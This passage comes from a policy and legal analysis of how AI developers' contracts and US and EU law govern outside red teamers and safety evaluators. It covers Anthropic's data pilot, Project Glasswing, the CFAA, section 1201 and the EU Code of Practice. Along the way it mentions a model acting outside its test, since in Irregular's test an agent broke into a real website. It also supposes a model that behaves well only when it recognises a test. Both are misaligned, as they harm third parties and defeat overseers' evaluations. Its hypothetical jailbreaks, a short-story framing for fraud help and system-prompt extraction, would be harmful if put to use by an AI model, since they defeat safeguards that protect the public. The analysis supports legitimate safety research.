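| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

Even small shares like these can contain the most important material. When clusters described misuse, Anthropic kept those that showed what users had attempted and redacted those that showed how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction. It also published the data the researchers received, so other people can check conclusions drawn from it, but not whether a particular redaction was justified.

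The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the data before sending Anthropic their first write-ups. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of the tool's methods. The final decision about what data to share belonged to the Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, not to the company's communications staff.

Anthropic's privacy rules also prevent one abuse of privacy as a ground for review, since a company could easily claim that an embarrassing statistic threatened its users' privacy. Under Anthropic's published threat model, unflattering findings about groups of users count as research results, such as the finding that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners. An agreement could still create a loophole by defining "confidential information" as broadly as OpenAI's Supplier wording does.

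So far the terms have had an easy test. Anthropic reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations, which is hardly damaging to the company. Oxford and METR were still completing their write-ups when Anthropic described the pilot in August. Anthropic had also chosen groups it already knew and trusted.

The pilot is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat red teamers, because it concerned usage data. The researchers were counting things that users had done, not trying to make Claude fail. Anthropic withheld misuse information about ways around its safeguards, which is the main thing red teamers produce. In a red-teaming contract, the same four grounds could let it withhold most of a report. In its October talks with embedded evaluators, Anthropic reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators, which suggests that it does not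 intend to offer the pilot's terms to everyone.

### An unflattering finding under both sets of terms

Suppose a researcher finds that a model helps with 40% of requests to write a fraudulent insurance claim, and nearly always helps when the user presents the claim as part of a short story. The 40% rate would embarrass the developer and interest insurers, while fraudsters could use the short-story framing.

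If she is an assessor under OpenAI's Supplier wording and the model is unreleased, the rate and the trick are both confidential. OpenAI could sensibly let her publish the rate and remove the trick, but it could also refuse both without explanation. She would still need its approval to publish after the launch. She might be able to avoid this by repeating the test from an ordinary account, since that work would arguably fall outside her contract.

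Under the Researcher wording, she could publish everything on launch day, as long as she had tested the launched version and her work was non-commercial or academic. OpenAI could not use the confidentiality terms to remove even the story trick. This is good for her freedom but strange as a security measure, because she is restricted from publishing the trick while hardly anyone can use the model, and free to publish it once any fraudster can.

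In Anthropic's pilot, the researcher would have to draw the finding from clusters of real conversations. She could publish the rate even if Anthropic disliked it. Anthropic would probably have removed the story trick before she saw the data, and told her briefly why. That seems close to the right result, because publication would inform insurers about the problem without helping fraudsters much.

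She and Anthropic might still argue about accuracy. Her figure would depend on Claude's judgement of which conversations counted as fraud, and Anthropic warns researchers that the tool sometimes assumes the worst about users. For example, if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic could object to her 40% in good faith, or use the same objection to delay a figure it found embarrassing. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the agreements who would settle the dispute. An outside referee could help, particularly one who could see the underlying data.

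### Project Glasswing

Confidentiality terms can also keep a warning from people who would act on it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave about 50 large companies and organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could look for weaknesses in important software. Quartz (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan among them.

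The partners were mostly looking for flaws in software rather than in Claude. But a serious flaw that Mythos finds in a hospital's network is also evidence of what Mythos could do for an attacker, so the discovery can be a safety finding about the model.

Partners signed agreements with confidentiality protections. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic at first said it would share partners' findings itself, which suggested that partners could not do so. A bank that found a flaw in payment software also used by a hundred smaller banks might then have had to wait for Anthropic to warn them.

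Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes the full letter. Gottheimer argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar systems, many of which would never get access. He accepted some vetting of who receives the information. He also asked OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its cybersecurity programme, and opposed any contract that impeded reports to the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies.

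Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that partners may now generally disclose that they take part and decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools and code. Partners may share these with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

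At least one partner quickly published something useful. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* points to an 18 May post by the security chief of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The post described how Mythos could combine several minor bugs, the kind companies leave in a backlog for years, into one serious attack. A security team without access to Mythos can use that information to reconsider which bugs it ignores.

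Gottheimer presented the change as a response to his letter, but the dates make this doubtful. According to CNA, Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rules in the week before 18 May, the day Quartz reports he sent the letter. Perhaps Anthropic already knew of his concerns. It may also have had commercial reasons to relax its rules, because OpenAI had just announced a rival programme, Daybreak, which Gizmodo describes as much less secretive.

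Anthropic told reporters that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset. According to CNA, the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

That account is plausible, because no bank wants criminals to know that it has just found many flaws in its systems, but it explains only part of the restriction. The bank's fear is a reason to stop Anthropic and the other partners from revealing those flaws, but not to stop the bank from revealing them itself. If the protections had existed only for the bank's benefit, it could have waived them whenever it wanted to warn someone, and Anthropic would have had little to relax. Perhaps the agreements used ordinary mutual confidentiality clauses and nobody thought hard enough about the smaller banks.

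### The security case for confidentiality

The partners' fear of attack is one example of a broader security argument for confidentiality. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make this argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but according to the paper's disclaimer, its views are not necessarily Google's. The paper draws on three workshops and consultation with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations.

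Giving outsiders privileged access to a model could create security risks for its developer. An outsider might collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its training to build something similar. Criminals might steal an evaluator's password. If an account stays open after the test has ended, an intruder could have months to use it.

Accidents can be just as damaging. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by weak protections. Developers therefore have good reason to question assessors closely about where they store the material they receive.

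Safety findings can also be sensitive, because an evaluation may reveal which attacks a model fails to resist and which defences its developer relies on. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results as a high risk for accidental exposure. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after the assessors have shown that they can protect it.

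This is a good argument for keeping some things secret, but it gives little support to an approval right. In the RUSI analysis, the greatest danger comes from letting outsiders modify a model's internal workings. Access to evaluation results and ordinary access to a model's answers are among the types with the lowest overall risk. Hurel and colleagues suggest contractual protections such as destroying data, ending access on a fixed date, agreeing on responsible disclosure, and reporting dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Their suggestions do not include a developer's right to approve publication.

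The authors also warn against blanket restrictions on access. They describe their risk ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. None of the incidents they use to illustrate the main types of risk began with an assessor's published report. This suggests that most of the security benefit comes from controlling access to models and data, and that a short embargo or the removal of a working attack could deal with much of the remaining risk. It doesn't prove that published reports are harmless, since developers may have removed the dangerous parts.

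Too much secrecy can also make a published finding impossible to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports describe the system tested, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the computing budget, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". When OpenAI also has to approve the report, it can decide how broadly to apply that exception. In one set of AISI cyber tests that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. Without knowing the budget, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a low token limit.

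## How terms are enforced and what US law allows

OpenAI can close a researcher's account within minutes. To win damages, it would have to persuade a judge or an arbitrator that she broke a valid promise and that the breach caused a loss. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that some developers had suspended accounts but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction under its terms. No US court appears to have decided since then whether a developer can make a safety researcher report a finding, get approval or stay silent, so lawyers have to reason from general contract law and from disputes over antivirus software, social media and police databases.

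### Suspension and loss of future access

A developer runs its private models on its own servers, so it can enforce its terms by disabling a researcher's account. It can do this without going to court because it is only withholding its own service, and its terms usually reserve a broad right to do so. A researcher who thinks her suspension was unfair has to sue. Courts have mostly rejected such suits from people banned by social media companies, and AI companies' terms often cap damages. Even if she won, she might get back only a few hundred dollars in fees, and the developer might have retired the model she was studying long before then.

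Refusing future access is easier still. Nobody has a right to a second grant of credits or another testing contract, so a developer that stops inviting an assessor breaks no agreement and doesn't have to give a reason.

Because of this, whether a clause would stand up in court matters less than one might expect. Even if a judge refused to enforce a ban on publishing jailbreaks, the developer could still suspend the researcher for unsolicited testing, and she would struggle to prove that her paper was the real reason. Researchers who campaigned for legal protection in 2024 argued in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a promise not to sue would still leave suspensions and technical limits in place, and they asked companies for protection against those too.

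Suspending access does not stop someone who has already downloaded a model's weights. The developer then has only its licence to rely on, and Henderson and Lemley doubt the licence offers much protection. A licence gives permission to do something copyright would otherwise forbid, and model weights may not be copyrightable.

### What a developer could win in court

A developer can bring a contract claim only against people who accepted the contract. Henderson and Lemley point out that if a researcher posts a model's answers online, strangers who find them never agreed to the developer's restrictions. Trade-secret law can sometimes apply to a recipient who knew that the material came from a broken promise, but that claim is separate and harder to make.

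The developer would also have trouble proving its loss. Contract damages are meant to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the researcher had kept the agreement. After an unauthorised safety paper, most of the harm would come from customers learning something true. The social media company X made a comparable claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X said the group had broken its terms and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that an AI developer could not easily recover losses from bad publicity as contract damages.

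An injunction, a court order to stop, would be more useful to a developer that learned of the paper before it went online. After that, an order achieves little. American judges dislike orders that prevent speech in advance, but they do issue them to enforce non-disclosure agreements, particularly to protect trade secrets. A reporting duty can therefore help a developer enforce a separate confidentiality clause, because the developer learns from the report that there is something to suppress.

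Hired assessors also risk being sued for misusing trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can award damages for the actual loss and, if the misuse was wilful and malicious, up to twice that amount on top. But the Act allows people to learn a secret through reverse engineering or independent discovery. A flaw that anyone could find by typing into a public chatbot is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, though the details of an unreleased model's training are much more likely to.

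### Whether each duty is enforceable

A clearly worded reporting duty in a signed contract is probably enforceable. Contracts often require one party to give the other information, as when a building surveyor must give a client a list of defects. But in its sharing policy, OpenAI only asks API users to report safety problems, and a judge might well read that as a request. Even if the duty were definite, to recover damages OpenAI would have to show what it lost because the researcher stayed silent, perhaps by proving that it would have fixed the flaw before someone exploited it. A court could order the researcher to hand over her results, but only if OpenAI already knew that she had some. The duty is therefore most effective against a paid assessor, because she can lose her fee.

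Whether a court would enforce an approval right depends more on who signed the contract. If an organisation with its own lawyers negotiated the contract and accepted such a right, a court would probably enforce it in most circumstances. The Supreme Court enforced a similar right in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for review but published a book without doing so. The Court gave the government all his profits from the book, although the government did not argue that it contained classified information. The ruling relied on the special trust placed in an intelligence officer, so it would be hard to apply to someone testing a chatbot.

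Courts in California and New York also read a duty of good faith into contracts. An assessor could invoke it if a developer failed to act on her draft for a year, or rejected it only to protect a product launch. But the duty usually cannot override a contract's plain terms. Because OpenAI's Supplier wording sets no standard for refusals, she would have to persuade a judge to supply one.

A confidentiality clause is the easiest of these terms to defend when it protects secrets that the developer supplied. It is more open to challenge when it covers the researcher's own results, especially evidence of danger. Judges can refuse to enforce a promise that violates public policy, but they do so sparingly and weigh the harm of secrecy against the value of enforcing contracts. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes further and voids any part of a contract that has the effect of concealing a public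 hazard. But the Act defines a hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to cause it again, so a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would seem to fall outside it.

Copyright law provides another argument against enforcing terms that stop researchers from publishing. Some courts won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright law allows people to copy, and Henderson and Lemley think this probably includes a model's outputs. A researcher could use this argument against an API term that barred her from publishing a chatbot's answers. It would help less for an assessor who had promised secrecy, because courts generally treat such a promise differently from a ban on copying.

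Henderson and Lemley accept that weak terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful misuse. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit than have companies do so by contract. Their "mirage" argument applies much better to terms that millions of people click through than to an assessor's negotiated agreement.

### Free speech and product reviews

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a private developer from requiring confidentiality. It also does not generally stop a court from enforcing a promise of confidentiality. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers had promised a political adviser anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar his claim against them. A researcher who signs a confidentiality clause is in a similar position to the newspapers. A government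 body that imposed the same clause, however, would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

Consumer-protection law has helped critics more. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its disks and download pages telling customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. When a magazine reviewed its firewall unfavourably in 1999, the company cited the restriction and demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general sued, and in *People v. Network Associates* (2003) a state trial court barred the company from using the language.

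The court found the notice's wording deceptive because it called the restrictions "rules and regulations", which might make customers think an outside authority had imposed them. The company's actual licence agreement did not contain the restrictions. The ruling did not outlaw bans on reviews, although people sometimes cite it that way. Nor did it decide whether a company may put an honest approval right in a contract that a customer has actually accepted. OpenAI's Supplier wording states its restriction plainly, so the case gives an assessor little help.

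Congress dealt with the issue more directly in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016. The Act voids terms in a form contract that stop individuals from publishing a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's goods, services or conduct, or that penalize them for doing so. A form contract has standard terms that a seller imposes without a meaningful chance to negotiate, which describes an ordinary API agreement well. A paper measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice looks very much like a performance assessment.

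The Act does not cover many of the researchers whom access terms restrict most. It protects only individuals who are parties to the contract, so it may not help when a university or nonprofit holds the account. It applies only to contracts used in selling or leasing, and a developer could argue that free early access involves neither. Bug bounty rules probably fall outside it for the same reason. It also excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so it would not cover many hired assessors, even if their contracts used standard terms.

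The Act also lets companies restrict some kinds of content, including trade secrets, confidential commercial information and potentially damaging computer code. A developer might therefore be able to forbid publication of working malware that its model wrote, while the researcher remained free to publish how often the model wrote it. The Act does not prevent a company from also requiring her to report the result.

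The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act. A researcher can't sue under it, but if a developer tries to enforce a term against her, she can argue that the term is void. It is less clear whether suspending someone for publishing counts as an illegal penalty. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI evaluation, perhaps partly because companies often send disputes with users to private arbitration, which produces no precedent.

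### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also allows some victims to sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000. For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms could count as hacking.

The Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not exceed authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

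This reasoning seems to protect a red teamer with a valid API account, because she is entitled to use the service even if the usage policy forbids some of her prompts. Her position is weaker if a jailbreak reveals something the developer meant to keep from all users, such as another customer's data. The Court also declined to decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can put information off limits.

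A suspended researcher who opens a new account takes a bigger risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The case predates *Van Buren* and involved a business that also evaded a technical block. Still, a researcher who receives such a letter from a developer should probably get legal advice before logging in again.

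Criminal charges are less likely than a civil claim. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reproduces the department's definition, which covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. The department also said that merely breaking a restriction in a website's terms does not justify federal charges. But the policy only guides federal prosecutors' discretion, so it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own hacking law.

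It is also uncertain how much AI research the policy covers. Testing whether an attacker can make an agent leak passwords is clearly security research, but testing whether a chatbot encourages an eating disorder probably isn't. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties, told the White House science office that the policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other non-security harms. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but it is right that the definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability".

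An AI developer's permission also covers only its own systems. When OpenAI's model broke into a real website during Irregular's test, the site's owner had not authorised anyone to do so. The CFAA generally requires intent, so a tester who honestly believed that her agent was inside a simulation has a good defence. A court might be less forgiving if she had seen the agent reach the open internet and let it continue.

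### Copyright law and jailbreaks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is copyrighted too, and researchers worried that the law might also cover getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists, but it may not cover tests for bias or harmful content.

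In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, wanted the exemption to cover research into AI trustworthiness more broadly. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected, partly because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and a broad exemption might let people tamper with the players.

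The Library of Congress (2024) adopted the Register's recommendations in a rule that took effect on 28 October and did not grant the AI exemption. But in giving her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that most of the testing researchers had described did not appear to violate section 1201 even without an exemption.

The Register of Copyrights considered three barriers that researchers face. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is still using valid login details, and most district courts have held that using valid login details without the owner's permission is not circumvention. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time, only require the researcher to slow down. A model's safeguards don't control access to a work either, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass through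 them. On the evidence before the Register, the system processed a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt. Breaking into the login system could still violate the law.

The Register thought the researchers' real problem was that companies control the platforms. In one example from the record, the image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher, who then opened two more accounts and finished his project. There was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201, and an exemption would not have kept his accounts open. The Register reasoned that an exemption might even have done some harm by implying that any testing it didn't cover was illegal.

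NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt. Developers often give a model these hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought a researcher who tricks the model into revealing them circumvents a technical measure. It also gave more weight than the Register to academics who said the law deterred them. The Register replied that the academics had named no project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

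The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, which a witness for the exemption co-wrote, argues that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak can still cite the Register's analysis in her defence. It warns that breaking encryption for non-security research probably remains illegal. Judges may find the Register's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

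Companies have also begun to test these theories against competitors. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, maker of an AI tool for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical, accusing it of using prompts to extract the tool's system prompt. The claims included breach of contract, trade-secret theft, unauthorised computer access and circumvention. A safety researcher's very different motives would not settle whether the same prompt counts as circumvention.

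According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on 28 October 2026 that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The renewals would include the security research exemption, so it will probably continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped the contested medical petition and the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December.

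Supporters of an AI research exemption would need better evidence than they offered in 2024. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a researcher abandoned a specific test because she feared a section 1201 claim, but would have gone ahead if losing her account had been the only risk.

### Disclosures a contract cannot forbid

Some laws protect people who report information to the authorities, regardless of what their contracts say. Most were written with employees in mind, so an outside researcher has to check whether each one covers her.

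Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual need not be an employee. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the SEC. An assessor who learned that a developer had lied to investors about a failed safety test could therefore report it to the SEC despite her contract. The rule would not protect her if the developer had told investors nothing misleading, even if the model was dangerous.

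Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, no individual, including an outside researcher, can be held liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers a court filing made under seal, but not a blog post or an email to a journalist. Its text mentions only trade-secret law, so a developer might still try to sue the researcher for breach of contract, though a court could well refuse on public policy grounds to punish a report of a crime.

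California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is the law most directly concerned with AI safety. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or appropriate people inside the company.

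These protections apply to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover outside researchers. An employee of METR may do almost the same work on the same model as an employee of OpenAI, but only the OpenAI employee is protected. This gap is hard to justify, given how much developers now rely on outside assessors.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents. The Act does not expressly override an outsider's confidentiality clause when she makes a report. But it also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an assessor has evidence of such a statement, the federal trade-secret immunity should protect a confidential report to a state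 official, because she is reporting a suspected violation of law.

This leaves a gap for safety findings. Suppose an assessor discovers that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the developer has said nothing false about it. She may have no evidence of a violation, in which case the trade-secret immunity and the SEC rule would give her little help. The part of SB 53 that protects warnings about lawful dangers applies only to employees. A contract could close the gap by allowing her to report serious dangers to a named public authority, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

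### University rules on publication

Universities often refuse to give sponsors approval rights over publications, even when the law would allow it. Academics need to publish to get jobs and promotion, and a doctoral student may be unable to graduate if a company blocks her thesis. Many universities therefore let a sponsor read a draft and delay publication for a limited period, commonly 30 to 90 days, but don't let the sponsor block it.

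Export controls give universities another reason to refuse restrictions on publication. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A university laboratory with students from China or Iran might need a government licence before they could join a project. The Export Administration Regulations avoid most of this trouble by excluding fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The exclusion covers results that the researchers intend to publish, and only if they have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

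A university can keep the exclusion while letting a sponsor check a draft for proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or for material that might compromise a patent, provided patent review causes only a temporary delay. A developer's right to reject a paper for any reason goes well beyond this. Anthropic's review rights in its usage-data pilot were narrower and came closer to what the rules allow. Its right to check for confidential information fits the rules well, but its right to remove information that could help people misuse Claude fits less well, because that information might be the researchers' own result.

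Losing the exclusion would not make a project illegal, but the university would have to examine the project and perhaps restrict who could work on it. That is a lot of effort for a few thousand dollars of API credits, even though much AI safety research involves nothing on a control list that would require a licence for most students, and the rules separately exclude public information. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled material that a developer shares in confidence, so a university that received secret model weights might need safeguards even if it kept full freedom to publish.

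University lawyers may never see the terms that a professor accepts by clicking a button. She usually has no authority to sign contracts for her university, so she may have bound only herself. This could help her if the developer tries to stop her from publishing, because the Consumer Review Fairness Act protects individuals who accept standard terms. If her university had signed the same terms on her behalf, she might have lost that protection but gained the support of the university's legal department.

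## What European rules allow

A researcher who loses her account for publishing a safety finding is unlikely to get it back through an American court. In the European Union, most of the leading developers have promised not to suspend or sue certain outside evaluators, under a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. An evaluator keeps this protection only if she follows the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by about six weeks and sometimes longer.

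### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Roughly, these are models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm if they failed or were misused. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also secure their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

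The Act gives independent researchers no right to test a model. Its preamble mentions external testing, but only as an alternative to internal testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, contains more specific commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, drafted its safety and security chapter, which sets out what signatories should do about systemic risk.

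Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other companies have to show compliance another way, and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that the Commission has said it will check them more strictly. But the Code's safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

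The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed any of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list. Many of the signatories make no model advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter.

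### Access and protection under Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter covers what a company does to keep track of a model's risks after release. Much of it is flexible. It lists eleven methods, such as bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels, which companies only have to take into account. The commitment on outside testing is firmer. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access", which probably means free of charge, to three things:

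- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question;
- that version's reasoning traces, if they exist;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

A company can skip this for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed, but usually not for a new flagship model.

This is much more than a researcher gets with $1,000 of API credits. But the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators must get access, and the company chooses them. The company must publish its criteria for assessing applications, and it may set stricter ones for the helpful-only version than for the public one. A rejected applicant can at least use the published criteria to dispute the decision.

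The Code also limits what a company may do with an evaluator's results. The company may store and analyse them only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the evaluator's inputs or outputs without her express permission. An evaluator with 200 prompts that extract instructions for making a poison could therefore keep them out of training, which OpenAI's Early Access Terms did not let her do. But the ban does not clearly cover a small filter that the company trains on her prompts to block similar requests, because the Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

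The most valuable promise is that the company will not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. This covers both lawsuits and account suspensions. An evaluator keeps the protection as long as she meets five conditions:

1. She does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
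2. She does not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If she comes across such data, she collects only what she needs, does not spread it, and deletes it as soon as she legally can.
3. She does not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
4. She does not use her findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain.
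5. She follows the company's published procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects people who make honest mistakes. An evaluator who misconfigured a simulation, as Irregular did in 2026, and let a model reach a real website would keep their protection under those conditions. The fifth condition has no such allowance, so read literally, it would remove protection from someone who misread the procedure and published two days early.

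Under the Code's fourth condition, telling a company that a paper will appear on a certain date does not count as a threat if the date follows a policy and timeline agreed in advance. OpenAI's bounty rules leave this point unclear.

The promise seems to cover only the evaluators a company has accepted, so a student in Lyon who jailbreaks ChatGPT from her own account probably can't rely on it. It includes nothing about refusing someone access next time. The company also makes the promise to the Commission, not to the evaluator, so an evaluator probably couldn't sue over it. An evaluator could complain to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Act gives the formal right to complain about a model's provider to businesses that build on the model.

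### The 30-business-day limit

Protection under the Code depends on the company's disclosure procedure, which is likely to begin with a report to the company. Reporting is therefore compulsory in practice for evaluators who want the protection, although the Code does not directly require it. An evaluator who publishes first breaks no law by doing so, but the company is then free to close her account or sue her.

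The Code lets each company write its own procedure. Its one fixed requirement is that the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is "exceptionally necessary". An evaluator who sends the company her results on Tuesday 1 September can normally publish by Tuesday 13 October, public holidays aside.

Under Measure 3.5, a company can delay publication of an evaluator's findings for a limited time but cannot block it. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules sets no limit on the delay, so those rules would not satisfy the measure if applied to evaluators.

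The researcher and the company could disagree about the starting date. A researcher might send a one-line warning on the day she notices a problem and count from then. The company could reply that it did not know of the findings until it had enough detail to reproduce them. She would be sensible to send the main evidence early and keep a dated copy, even if she is still writing the paper.

It is also unclear which findings the procedure covers. A jailbreak is fairly easy to describe as a vulnerability, but a measurement of how often a model flatters its users is not. But the time limit refers to "findings" in general, so a cautious evaluator would probably report everything.

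#### The exception for dangerous findings

A company may impose a longer delay if, for example, publication "would materially increase the systemic risk". Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a released model to explain, step by step, how to make a nerve agent. If the company can't block the prompt within six weeks, publishing it would be dangerous, and a longer delay seems right. The exception ought to cover the prompt but not how often the safeguards failed. But its wording refers to disclosing the findings as a whole, so a company could try to use it to hold back the entire paper.

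Suppose the researcher finds that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. This is a serious finding because loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But hardly anyone could use the paper to cause harm. The exception depends on the effects of publication, not how alarming the result is, so the company should have to let her publish on time. A company facing bad headlines may be tempted to treat an alarming result as if it were dangerous to publish.

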